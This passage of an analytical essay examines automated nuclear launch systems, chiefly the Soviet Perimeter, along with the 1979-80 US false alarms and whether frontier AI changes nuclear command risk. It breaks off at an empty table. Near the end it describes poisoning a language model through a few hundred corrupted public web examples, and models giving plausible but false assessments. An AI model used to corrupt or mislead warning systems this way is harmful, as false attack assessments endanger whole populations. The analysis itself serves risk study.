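The procedure assumed that the leaders were alive and willing to decide, and Soviet planners doubted both. They feared that the Pershing II, an American missile based in West Germany, could destroy Moscow within about six minutes of launch. Konstantin Chernenko, who was in power when the Soviet Union tested Perimeter, was also in poor shape to make any decision, as he was close to death and spent much of his time in hospital. Leonid Brezhnev was healthier in 1972, when an exercise required him to push a launch button, but a general who was there recalled that he "trembled" and asked whether it was definitely an exercise, according to History News Network.

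Lower-ranking officers were also a problem. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot, reports that many officers who received launch orders in exercises tried to call headquarters to check them. The essay draws heavily on the journalist David Hoffman's history of the arms race. Checking is sensible in peacetime, but it is useless if headquarters no longer exists. Perimeter was meant to work without either the leaders or the missile crews.

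### From the switch to the silos

Perimeter is idle until someone turns it on. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff (which ran the Soviet armed forces) gives advance permission to fire. Hoffman, quoted in The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"*, calls this the "permission sanction". Duty officers then go down to a deep bunker, a hardened concrete sphere.

The system now uses instruments to check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shock, a flash of light, radiation or a jump in air pressure. It also tests whether it can still reach the General Staff. If it detects signs of explosions and cannot reach the General Staff, authority to launch passes to the officers in the bunker.

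Those officers can fire the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. The rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to any surviving nuclear missiles, which then launch from their silos without any action by their own crews.

The best public description of the system in action is *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article by Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command. It reconstructs a test on 13 November 1984 that American intelligence tracked but did not at first find unusual. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent an activation message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the station could not have fired anything without it. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew to within radio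 range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of them launched and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

The test showed that Perimeter could send an order from a radio station to a missile in its silo without any crew in between. The test did not include a nuclear attack, so it could not show that the sensors would recognise one, and there is no public record of the part that checks the launch conditions working. The historian P. D. Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, notes that some former Soviet officials doubted the system's reliability and others questioned whether it was ever fully deployed.

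### No step needs a machine that learns

The table assigns each step to a kind of machine. Russia has not published Perimeter's software, so the third column is an inference from what each step has to do.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The General Staff sends permission and part of the unlock codes | People, over a radio link |
| Detecting explosions | Instruments measure shock, light, radiation and pressure | Signal processing |
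| Looking for the leaders | The system tests its links to the General Staff | Rule-based automation |
| Combining the conditions | Permission, explosions and silence must all be present | Rule-based automation |
| Releasing the command rockets | Officers in the bunker act | People |
| Broadcasting | The rockets transmit launch codes in flight | Rule-based automation |
| Launching | The missiles receive the codes and fire | Rule-based automation |

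The detecting step is the hardest technically, but even there thresholds are enough, because a nearby nuclear explosion produces an enormous signal. It is much easier to recognize than the faint bright spot that a warning satellite must distinguish from sunlit cloud. The combining step takes one line of logic. Because it has the consistency that Messmer stresses in rule-based systems, engineers could test it with simulated inputs and know what it would do.

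The conditions also protect against some false alarms. The false alarm that Petrov faced in 1983 would not have triggered Perimeter, because it responds to explosions rather than launches. Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might set the system off. Korobushin answered that the system was not on, and that the Soviet leadership would activate it only during a crisis. An earthquake could plausibly shake the ground and cut the telephone lines at the same time, which would trigger a system that relied on those two signs alone. An earthquake produces no radiation, so a rule that also required radiation would prevent this.

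Leaving the system off most of the time reduces the risk of a false trigger less than it seems to. Suppose the General Staff switches it on for ten days in ten years. If errors were spread evenly over time, this would cut the risk by a factor of 365. But those ten days would fall in the worst crisis of the decade, when real explosions are most likely and links are most likely to fail through jamming or sabotage. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly increased in a crisis.

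A rule of this kind also can't tell who caused an explosion. If a Soviet warhead exploded by accident, or China carried out a single strike, every sensor would correctly detect a nuclear explosion. If the explosion also cut communications, the rule's conditions would be met, and the surviving missiles would launch at their assigned targets regardless of who was responsible. Better sensors would not solve this, because someone would still have to judge what the explosion meant. In the usual account of Perimeter, only the officers in the bunker remained to do that.

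### Whether anyone had to push the button

Korobushin's account leaves those officers out. He told Hines that the Soviet Union had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles, even if every command centre was destroyed and every leader was dead. He said light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button."

Nine months later Hines asked Viktor Surikov about this. Surikov had spent more than 30 years building and testing missiles and their control systems. According to Hines and colleagues, Surikov said he and his staff had designed exactly this trigger, with sensors for seismic shock, light and radiation. He had presented it to the director of his institute and to Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry, and both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General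 Staff, then turned it down. Surikov said Korobushin had advised the rejection.

If Surikov is right, then Korobushin himself had stopped the automatic system he described as already in service. Korobushin may have been describing the design he remembered rather than the system the Soviet Union built. He may also have wanted to impress his visitor, since he brought the system up to show that American plans for striking the Soviet leadership would have been futile. Or he may have meant only that no missile crew would have to push a button, which fits every account. Both interviews survive as summaries from notes, not as transcripts, so their wording cannot settle which explanation is correct.

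Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence industry for the party's Central Committee, supports Korobushin's account in an interview summarised in *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010). In Katayev's version, the leadership could fire the command rockets directly if it detected an attack and had no time for normal procedures, or it could unblock the sensors and let those fire the rockets. But Katayev is not a fully independent witness, because the Korobushin interview took place in his office and he joined in. Hines and his co-authors write that they tried to question people separately to stop their accounts from influencing one another, but did not always manage it.

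Katayev's first trigger also suggests that Perimeter may not be limited to retaliating after an attack has landed. If the leadership could fire the command rockets directly, it could use them to launch on warning, and a false alarm would then be as dangerous as in the ordinary system.

Blair's account, the first to reach a wide audience, said that a small team had to be present to "carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". Readers often mistake this for a description of a fully automatic machine, though the team members do sound more like operators than decision-makers. Blair based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system, and American officials confirmed key details. He is the main source for the activation codes, the 1984 test and the bypassing of local crews.

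The accounts from 2009 give the officers a larger role. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had helped build Perimeter, described the system to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) retells his version in four steps: activation, detection, loss of contact, and a human decision. Yarynich thought the officers might well refuse to fire. He called them a "last layer of sanity" and asked what the point of firing would be with half the globe wiped out.

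Hoffman's version is close to Yarynich's. He told ABC News that the officers were a "so-called human firewall" and that the system "wasn't fully automatic." He uses "Dead Hand" for a separate, completely automatic design, which he says the Soviet leadership considered and rejected, and he told Daily Kos (2009) that it seemed too risky. But he is less hopeful than Yarynich about the crew, and wrote that well-drilled officers would naturally push the button once the checklist was complete. Hoffman also drew on Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. His other main source was a large collection of Katayev's papers, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. Yet Katayev's own interview differs from Hoffman's leading account of a human firewall, describing sensors that fire the rockets on their own.

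On balance, the semi-automatic version has better support. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and Yarynich had worked on the system. But the evidence consists of a few people's memories and one man's notebooks. Later writers have not always distinguished between the two versions. A RAND analysis of accidental war between the United States and Russia describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. A reader would probably take this to mean the fully automatic version, although the semi-automatic version, with three officers in a bunker, also allows a launch without real-time commands from leaders.

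The number of officers matters as well as their presence, because a system can keep a human in the loop and still remove nearly all the humans who used to be there. In 1985 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and in the ordinary system one crew that refused to fire would have stopped only the few missiles under its control. According to Beudot, the Perimeter bunker had three duty officers. If they were willing to fire, nobody further down could refuse.

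The dispute hardly matters to the claim that launch automation needs no frontier AI. An engineer could turn the semi-automatic version into the automatic one by connecting the rule's output to the rockets instead of to a light in the bunker. Surikov's team had a design for this by the mid-1980s, but a marshal blocked it.

### What "improved" might mean

Russia appears to have kept Perimeter. Blair said in 2009 that, as far as he knew, it was essentially unchanged, while Hoffman saw some signs that Russia had begun to shut parts of it down. Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer of the Russian missile forces, later told a Russian newspaper that the system was working and "has even been improved."

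Yesin's statement that Perimeter had been "improved" is not enough to show that Russia has added machine learning to it. He did not say what had changed, and The National Interest remarks that even what he meant by "functioning" is unclear. Better radios would count as an improvement, and so would new command rockets, which were probably needed after three decades. ABC News also mentioned upgrades over the years but gave no details. These statements are evidence that Russia maintains the system. The lack of any mention of machine learning doesn't rule it out, because a government that added a neural network to its most secret command system would be unlikely to announce it. A convincing claim would need a technical description, a contract, or a witness who had worked on the change.

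A learned component would fit most naturally in the sensors. A classifier trained on seismic records might separate explosions from earthquakes more accurately than a threshold does. That modest change could make a false trigger less likely, but it would also make the system harder to check. Replacing the officers with a trained model would be a far bigger step, and nothing Yesin said suggests that Russia has taken it.

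Yesin was also pessimistic about the system's usefulness. By the time Perimeter operates, he said, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first attack, a limit that no improvement to the software would remove.

### The American rocket that carried a human order

The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders. From the 1960s until 1991, the Air Force ran the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which put radio transmitters on a small number of rockets, in its later years on Minuteman II missiles in Missouri. If an attack had destroyed the ordinary communication links, a crew would have recorded the order in the transmitter and launched the rocket, which would have repeated the message to forces across a large part of the world.

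The American system resembled Perimeter only in using a rocket to transmit orders. It had no sensors to detect explosions, and it did not check whether the president was alive. A person with authority had to give the order, and the people who heard it had to confirm that it was genuine and then carry it out. Perimeter's rockets transmitted directly to the missiles. Of the six tasks of nuclear command, the American system automated only transmission, while Perimeter also automated launching and part of assessment.

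Korobushin complained to Hines about a system he called "L-492", which he said used the president's recorded voice. He may have meant the American rocket system, which the Air Force designated 494L. He added that in 1977 the Soviet Union had developed something "similar but better" that could order missile launches. If he meant the command rockets, the most famous example of launch automation was developed partly in response to an American radio relay.

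The United States instead prepared for the death of its leaders by giving senior commanders authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair called this an American version of the doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority", and in 1993 he presumed that some such arrangement was still in force. The Soviet Union's Perimeter checks the same conditions but leaves most of the work to instruments. A government that fears decapitation can therefore choose between trusting more officers and trusting more machinery, and both options existed before language models.

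### Would a leader ever hand it over?

Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, makes the political argument most plainly in his June 2026 essay on AI Frontiers. He thinks AI makes nuclear war more likely through arms races, misjudgement and faster weapons, but that no government will let a machine decide to start one. He reasons that a machine could start a nuclear war only if a leader followed its advice in the crisis or had handed it the decision beforehand. He considers both extremely unlikely under any form of government.

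Singer's main reason is that top politicians trust their own judgement. He argues that a president who would not let a computer choose a Supreme Court justice will not let one decide whether to start a nuclear war, and that in a democracy even proposing this could end a career. Authoritarian leaders, he argues, are even less willing to hand important decisions to other people or machines. His example is China, where only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch.

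He adds that armed forces want AI for work that changes quickly, such as tracking thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military had published to suppliers, which found none for nuclear decisions. The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a military is unlikely to advertise for such a system in public. Still, it fits what Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk. He said that when he suggested a promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, people from the Defense Department found it weird and asked why anyone would do that.

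Perimeter is a test of this argument, and the result is mixed. The Soviet Union was an authoritarian state with power concentrated in a few men, and it prepared in advance to take the launch decision out of their hands. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* quotes Yarynich, who saw this as the attraction: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Hoffman and Blair both told ABC News that Perimeter took pressure off the leaders. A leader unsure whether a warning was real could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Brezhnev holding the button in 1972 doesn't look much like the leaders Singer describes, who are confident and jealous of their authority.

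Singer could reply that Soviet leaders gave up very little, because they decided whether to turn the system on, and the launch decision passed to others only if they were dead or out of reach. This is a good reply, and it probably describes how most leaders would see it. But it limits his argument to leaders who expect to survive long enough to decide. States usually build a dead hand because they fear a decapitation strike, and when they do, their leaders' self-confidence does the least to stop them from delegating.

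The Soviet Union's rejection of the automatic trigger does not fit his explanation either. In Surikov's account, a senior party official approved the design and professional soldiers stopped it. Hoffman attributes the rejection to risk. The fully automatic version seems to have failed because people who understood missile control did not trust it, not because politicians refused to share power. That is still reassuring, but it depends on the soldiers' opinion of the technology. A dictator who fears that his generals will plot against him might even prefer a machine.

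Intuition about what leaders would never do has also been wrong about Perimeter. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

### Lin's caricature

Lin's argument is narrower than Singer's, and part of it holds up well. The caricature of ChatGPT with the launch codes draws attention away from the uses that deserve it. Most applications, he writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, fall between the absurd and the harmless. For example, AI might predict which missile parts are about to fail or plan a cruise missile's route. Debating whether a chatbot should hold the codes doesn't help anyone judge these uses. Perimeter doesn't count against this point, since it neither contained nor needed a language model.

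His claim that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision goes much further, because it covers any computer, "AI-enabled or otherwise", including rule-based machines. Surikov's design is hard to reconcile with that claim. A team of professional engineers developed it, the head of a major institute and a party secretary approved it, and only the chief of the General Staff stopped it. That makes it a serious proposal, even though it failed. Lowther and McGiffin more recently proposed an American system that would choose from a list approved in advance and launch, though their plan had much less backing.

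Lin's claim can be defended on the grounds that no computer has ever been offered "the actual decision", because in both schemes a human leader makes it beforehand, by activating the system or approving the list, and the computer only checks whether the conditions have been met. But defended this way, the claim loses most of its content. It would also hold for a government that connected a language model to its missiles and told it to fire if it judged that an attack had begun, because a leader would have approved that arrangement too.

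Perimeter also does not match Lin's human chain of command well. Blair describes it as sending the launch order from a radio station to a rocket and from the rocket to the missiles, with no local crew taking part. It would be more accurate to say that no state is known to have fielded a system that launches without any human action, and that nobody has seriously proposed using a language model for the job. The first part of that claim depends on whether Yarynich and Hoffman are right about the bunker.

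Lin also wants to keep people in the decision because wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in it. Yarynich hoped for something similar from the officers in the bunker. Their job was also the one part of Perimeter that a fixed rule does badly. They might ask whether the explosions came from an attack or an accident, whether the silence meant that Moscow was gone, and whether firing would do anyone any good. Improving the threshold does not settle these questions, but a frontier model would at least produce an answer to each. So although a state needs no frontier AI to automate a launch, a government that shared the Soviet marshal's distrust of a crude trigger might more readily accept a machine that appears to exercise judgement.

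## The view that procedures matter more than the kind of software

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, suspects that the layout of a nuclear command network and the assumptions behind its procedures are a larger danger than the kind of machine it uses. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he notes that people already base nuclear decisions on computer-processed information, and he doubts that it matters much whether AI did some of the processing. He offers this view tentatively and says he has no good bottom line. His evidence is an alarm in June 1980 that American officers doubted almost at once but took 32 minutes to end.

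### A test message full of zeros

In 1980 four American command posts watched for a Soviet missile attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, received data from every warning sensor and sent its analysis to the other three. These were the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the warning satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with some of the raw data.

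NORAD checked its lines by continuously sending the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A small communications computer assembled the message. In May 1980 one of that computer's chips, which cost 46 or 47 cents depending on the source, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so a report of 000 missiles could arrive as 002 or 200.

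The error arose after NORAD's main computers had finished their analysis. NORAD's screens received their data by another route and never showed an attack. Nobody at NORAD could see what the faulty computer was sending. If SAC phoned to ask about the missiles on its display, NORAD could truthfully answer that its screens showed none.

The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and a display in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Podvig points out that the standard explanation, stray 2s, can't account for the 9,000 or for the 6 missiles that the Pentagon saw a week later. If the message stored digits in the usual binary form, one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2, but a 6 or a 9 needs two wrong bits. The chip probably still caused the alarms.

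### Thirty-two minutes

When a display suggested an attack, the posts could hold three levels of conference call. A missile display conference connected duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but no one had ever convened one.

The table follows Podvig's reconstruction of the night of 3 June.

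| Minutes after first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| About 4 | SAC's display clears; crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
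| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports "no" |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
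| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Shortly after the first conference began, a display also showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already hit the United States. Officers in the Pentagon had reason to doubt this because they were in the United States themselves.

The surviving documents conflict in several places. Senators Hart and Goldwater put the start of the incident at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, puts it at 0525 in a time zone that Podvig could not identify. Only Hart and Goldwater mention a call from SAC to NORAD in the opening moments. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Jimmy Carter, leaves out the point at which SAC's display cleared and the engines stopped.

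The accounts conflict more seriously on when NORAD ruled out an attack. NORAD's paper puts this one minute into the first conference. According to the memo to Carter, the Pentagon asked for NORAD's assessment only when it raised the call to the higher level, about nine minutes later. NORAD had an interest in looking prompt, but if its times are right, the Pentagon called in senior commanders to discuss an attack that the responsible command had already dismissed.

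The documents also differ on why the Pacific Command's aircraft took off. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, passed to the Pentagon attributes the takeoff to the missile indications. The Department of Defense memo attributes it to the conference itself. The memo's account supports Podvig's argument better, because it would mean that a step in a procedure launched the plane after the officers had stopped believing the display.

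Two accounts of the president's emergency command plane seem to conflict because their dates were mixed up. Podvig tries to reconcile reports that the plane taxied into position on 3 June with a White House note that it "didn't move", but the note, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), describes the afternoon of 6 June, when the same fault caused another alarm.

By then engineers had installed software meant to catch a repeat of the error. They had also put the computers back into the arrangement of 3 June to try to reproduce it. The error came back, and the new software did not immediately identify it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews started their engines again. A missile display conference ended after about two minutes, once NORAD had reported no attack, but SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

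### Did the people work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people corrected the machine's error before anyone did anything irrevocable. They report that officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, since the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

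The senators also explain the threat assessment conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, because he sees no reason to have held even the lower-level conference if everyone already thought the data were false. He suspects that the officers followed their checklists because no checklist included the option of distrusting the display. He argues that people who assume the Soviet Union could attack at any minute write procedures around that assumption, and that it also shapes what officers regard as sound judgement.

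SAC's engine starts are easier to defend. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the United States used to keep nuclear bombers in the air but now kept them on the ground, where missiles could destroy them. SAC therefore had to raise their alert status on any missile warning, "however unlikely". Starting an engine has minor consequences and is easy to undo, so it makes sense to do it on weak evidence and to demand much stronger evidence for a launch. This defence is weaker for 6 June, when officers knew the system was producing false numbers and SAC still waited 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

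The officers had plenty of practice at dismissing alarms. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and 147 conferences, about two a week, on possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in the same period. The memo to Carter, however, raises the concern that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

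Another concern is that the alarm lasted longer than the roughly 30 minutes an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same fault could have been more dangerous during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater had the opposite worry, that a real attack might follow a burst of stray data while officers were still looking for a computer fault. Podvig points out that a garbled display would no longer reassure officers trained to expect that an enemy might garble it deliberately.

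The repairs give Podvig's view some support, since most of them changed the network or its rules. NORAD stopped using the attack format for its test message and gained a display of what it was sending out. The posts kept a telephone line open between them. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now in most cases had to compare NORAD's analysis with the direct sensor data first. Other repairs were technical, including stronger automatic checks on whether messages had changed in transmission. False reports continued despite the repairs, according to *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from about 1985 by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

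Procedures are harder for outsiders to observe than machines, which is a problem if procedures matter this much. The Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alerts* (1980) describes a call in which commanders went over the new warning procedures. When the US government released the memo in January 2025, it still withheld the procedures themselves.

### The attack that came from a test

On 9 November 1979 the displays at all four American posts showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later the CIA director, Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and told that 250 missiles were on the way, then 2,200. A minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. NORAD officers told Hart that they had thought a false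 alarm very probable almost from the start. If both accounts are right, the officers' doubts were slow to reach Brzezinski.

NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. The usual explanation is that somebody loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later said that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

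Lin claims in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have believed the attack. That would be true only if the simulation had replaced the output of every sensor, which it had not. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. An AI connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received nothing alarming, whereas one fed by the contaminated computer would probably have reported an attack, as would a simple rule in the same place.

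Lin's example therefore supports Podvig's view more than a worry specific to AI. The independent sensor feeds averted the danger, and they would have been just as useful with a neural network in the chain.

### What Petrov could not check

Independent feeds would have helped less in the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, because the satellite system itself produced the false signals. An officer who rechecked its data would have found the same signals. Checking the alarm required a sensor that worked on a different principle, such as radar, but radar could not detect missiles until they were well on their way.

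Petrov's refusal to believe the warning was not the only safeguard against war, although the popular account says he saved the world. Podvig writes that Petrov "apparently" concluded that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, but adds that the real story is a bit more complicated. One complication is that Soviet procedure normally required radars to confirm a satellite warning, some 16 minutes later, before a launch. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors should still have waited for the radars, which would have found nothing. By dismissing it, he may have spared the Soviet leadership a very dangerous quarter of an hour in which frightened people could have broken their own rules.

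Podvig still uses Petrov as a standard, writing that a human operator who can't reach the kind of conclusion Petrov did won't really help. Yet Petrov's reasoning, that a real attack would involve more missiles, works only for small false attacks. An officer at SAC who applied it on 3 June 1980 would have dismissed the 2 missiles on the display, and 18 seconds later would have seen 200. In November 1979 it would have made the alarm more convincing, because 2,200 missiles is about what an officer would expect in a real war.

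Lin gives another reason to look beyond the software, arguing that nobody can judge the risk of AI in nuclear command without considering the forces it would help control. A state that got rid of its silo-based missiles, for example, would have less reason to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous whatever caused it.

### The reply: faults do not transfer

Podvig's own thought experiment weakens his argument. He asks the reader to imagine that SAC's officers in 1980 had been looking at a sophisticated AI's written assessment instead of a number. He says that calling NORAD might not have helped them if NORAD did not know how the AI had produced the assessment. In that case the kind of software matters, at least to the people trying to find out whether it is wrong.

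In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) defend this more general point. They survey military systems that people call AI, from face recognition to maintenance planning, and argue that a criticism of one often fails to apply to another. A face-recognition system may be biased by people's appearance. A system that monitors Russian radio traffic doesn't have that problem, but it may misunderstand a local dialect. Even two systems that use language models can carry different risks. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER uses one mainly to find policy documents, so it is much less likely to make things up than a chatbot that drafts reports. Wood and colleagues therefore want researchers and officials to name the system they mean instead of arguing about "AI" in general.

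They do not discuss nuclear warning, and they concede a good deal to Podvig. They write that whether a military may use a system usually depends more on the context of use than on the system itself. They also note that a system for analysing intelligence and one for choosing targets can make the same mistake, with far worse results in the second case. Their claim is compatible with Podvig's if he means that the network and procedures determine how much damage an error can do, and conflicts with it only if he means that all errors are equally easy to notice and repair.

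The table sorts the faults by the four kinds of machine. Its entries combine points from Podvig, Lin, and Wood and colleagues with inferences from how each machine works.

| Fault | Signal processing | Rule-based automation | Machine-learning decision support | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False input gives false output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People follow a checklist despite their doubts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
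| Automation bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps more |
| An enemy can corrupt it through training data | No | No | Yes | Yes, including through public text |
| No one can trace an output to a reason | No | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| Fluent but false explanation | No | No | Not unless it writes text | Yes |
| Answer shifts with wording | No | No | Not wording, but small changes in data | Yes |

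The faults that mattered most in 1979 and 1980 are common to every kind of software. Any system would have passed on the bad data from the failed chip or the stray simulation, and the checklists would have told officers to call the same conferences. Wood and colleagues treat automation bias as common to decision-support systems with and without AI, and a plain counter on a screen was enough to send bomber crews running to their aircraft twice in four days.

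A language model would not fail in all the same ways as the faulty communications computer. Suppose one had read NORAD's data, sent each post a short written assessment, and one night wrongly reported an attack. The officers could still have noticed that the sensors had detected nothing, provided they kept the direct feeds. They also noticed that the numbers followed no logical pattern, but a language model's error probably would not have shown this sign. The chip produced nonsense, such as 220 missiles that had already landed, whereas a language model is trained to produce plausible text. If an officer asked it for reasons, those would probably sound plausible too.

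Their remaining clue, that different posts saw different numbers, would also be weaker. If every post received the same assessment, officers would have no discrepancy to notice. If each post ran its own copy of the model, the copies might disagree even when everything was working, and officers used to such disagreement could no longer take it as a sign of a fault. Models often contradicted themselves in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, though it tested policy advice, not assessments of warning data.

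Wood and colleagues go further and call everything a language model writes a fabrication that often happens to be true, because the model only produces likely text. Many researchers would dispute that description, but the argument here depends only on the narrower point that the fluency of a model's assessment is not evidence of an attack. Sellers can obscure this point. The maker of the military search tool iFinder, for example, claims that its chatbot cannot fabricate because it draws on checked data. Wood and colleagues think that claim is almost certainly false.

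Trained systems also give an enemy a new way to do what Hart and Goldwater feared. In 1980 an attacker who wanted to feed stray data to SAC would have had to get into the warning network. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 corrupted examples compromised a language model. Most such models learn partly from public web pages, where an attacker could plant the examples years ahead. Nobody has shown that this would work against a military warning system, and a state could train its model on protected data, but a fixed rule can't be corrupted this way.

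A neural network is also harder to repair. After June 1980, engineers checked more than 400 circuits and over 3,000 wires, and several laboratories examined the suspect chip for tarnish. They ruled out tarnish but still blamed the chip. With a neural network, they could have inspected every parameter without finding one that had failed. Engineers can in principle trace a simple machine, but they may still be unable to prove what it did on a particular night. Brown later had to tell Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. Engineers could at least change the message so that a stray 2 no longer looked like a missile. It is hard to think of an equally simple repair for a model that sometimes misjudges an ambiguous report.

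The kind of software affects what an officer needs to catch a false alarm much more than it affects whether the alarm can start a war, since that depends on what the alarm is allowed to trigger. The rule that SAC adopted in 1980, to compare the processed warning with the direct sensor data, would work with any of the four machines. But if a government replaced both displays with a single assessment, an officer who doubted a fixed rule could still ask an engineer which condition had set it off, while one who doubted a language model could only ask the model to explain its assessment.

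## The view that frontier AI matters through intelligence, targeting and cyberattack

Some specialists accept that a government can automate a launch without frontier AI, but still think frontier AI raises the risk of nuclear war. They expect the added risk to come from outside the launch system. AI may change what leaders believe about an attack, and how confident they are that their own weapons would survive one and their orders would get through.

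Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, made this case in September 2025. He argues that risk assessments must also cover the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and networks that feed nuclear command. For example, a vision model with no nuclear purpose may label vehicles in drone footage. An analyst may put those labels into a report on enemy movements, and another analyst may use that report to judge whether the enemy is preparing to strike. A wrong label could then reach a president as one sentence in a confident assessment.

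Language models seem even further removed from nuclear weapons, and Shanahan thinks people underestimate them for that reason. He wants American leaders to insist on disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options, since its influence may go unnoticed and there may be no time to ask about it in a crisis.

### Is AI already in nuclear command?

Shanahan reported no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as being integrated into nuclear systems. The Initiative is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

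The two statements could both be right if AI is entering the work around nuclear command but not the command system itself. The Initiative's examples are intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment. Most of these are what Shanahan calls adjacent systems, and he considered AI's spread into those "all but certain".

That doesn't remove the whole conflict, because American officers have asked for AI inside the system too. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, as saying that AI had to be part of the next generation of NC3. He wanted it to choose the fastest and safest path for a message from the president to the forces, since a human operator could not tell which of many links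 an enemy had compromised. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that his command was developing AI decision-support tools. He wanted to give a president options in minutes instead of hours.

Progress since then looks modest. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work. Its example of progress is NC3 cybersecurity. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two missile-warning projects. One is machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to remove false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The other is a Pentagon plan to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss.

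| Use of AI | What the public evidence shows | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
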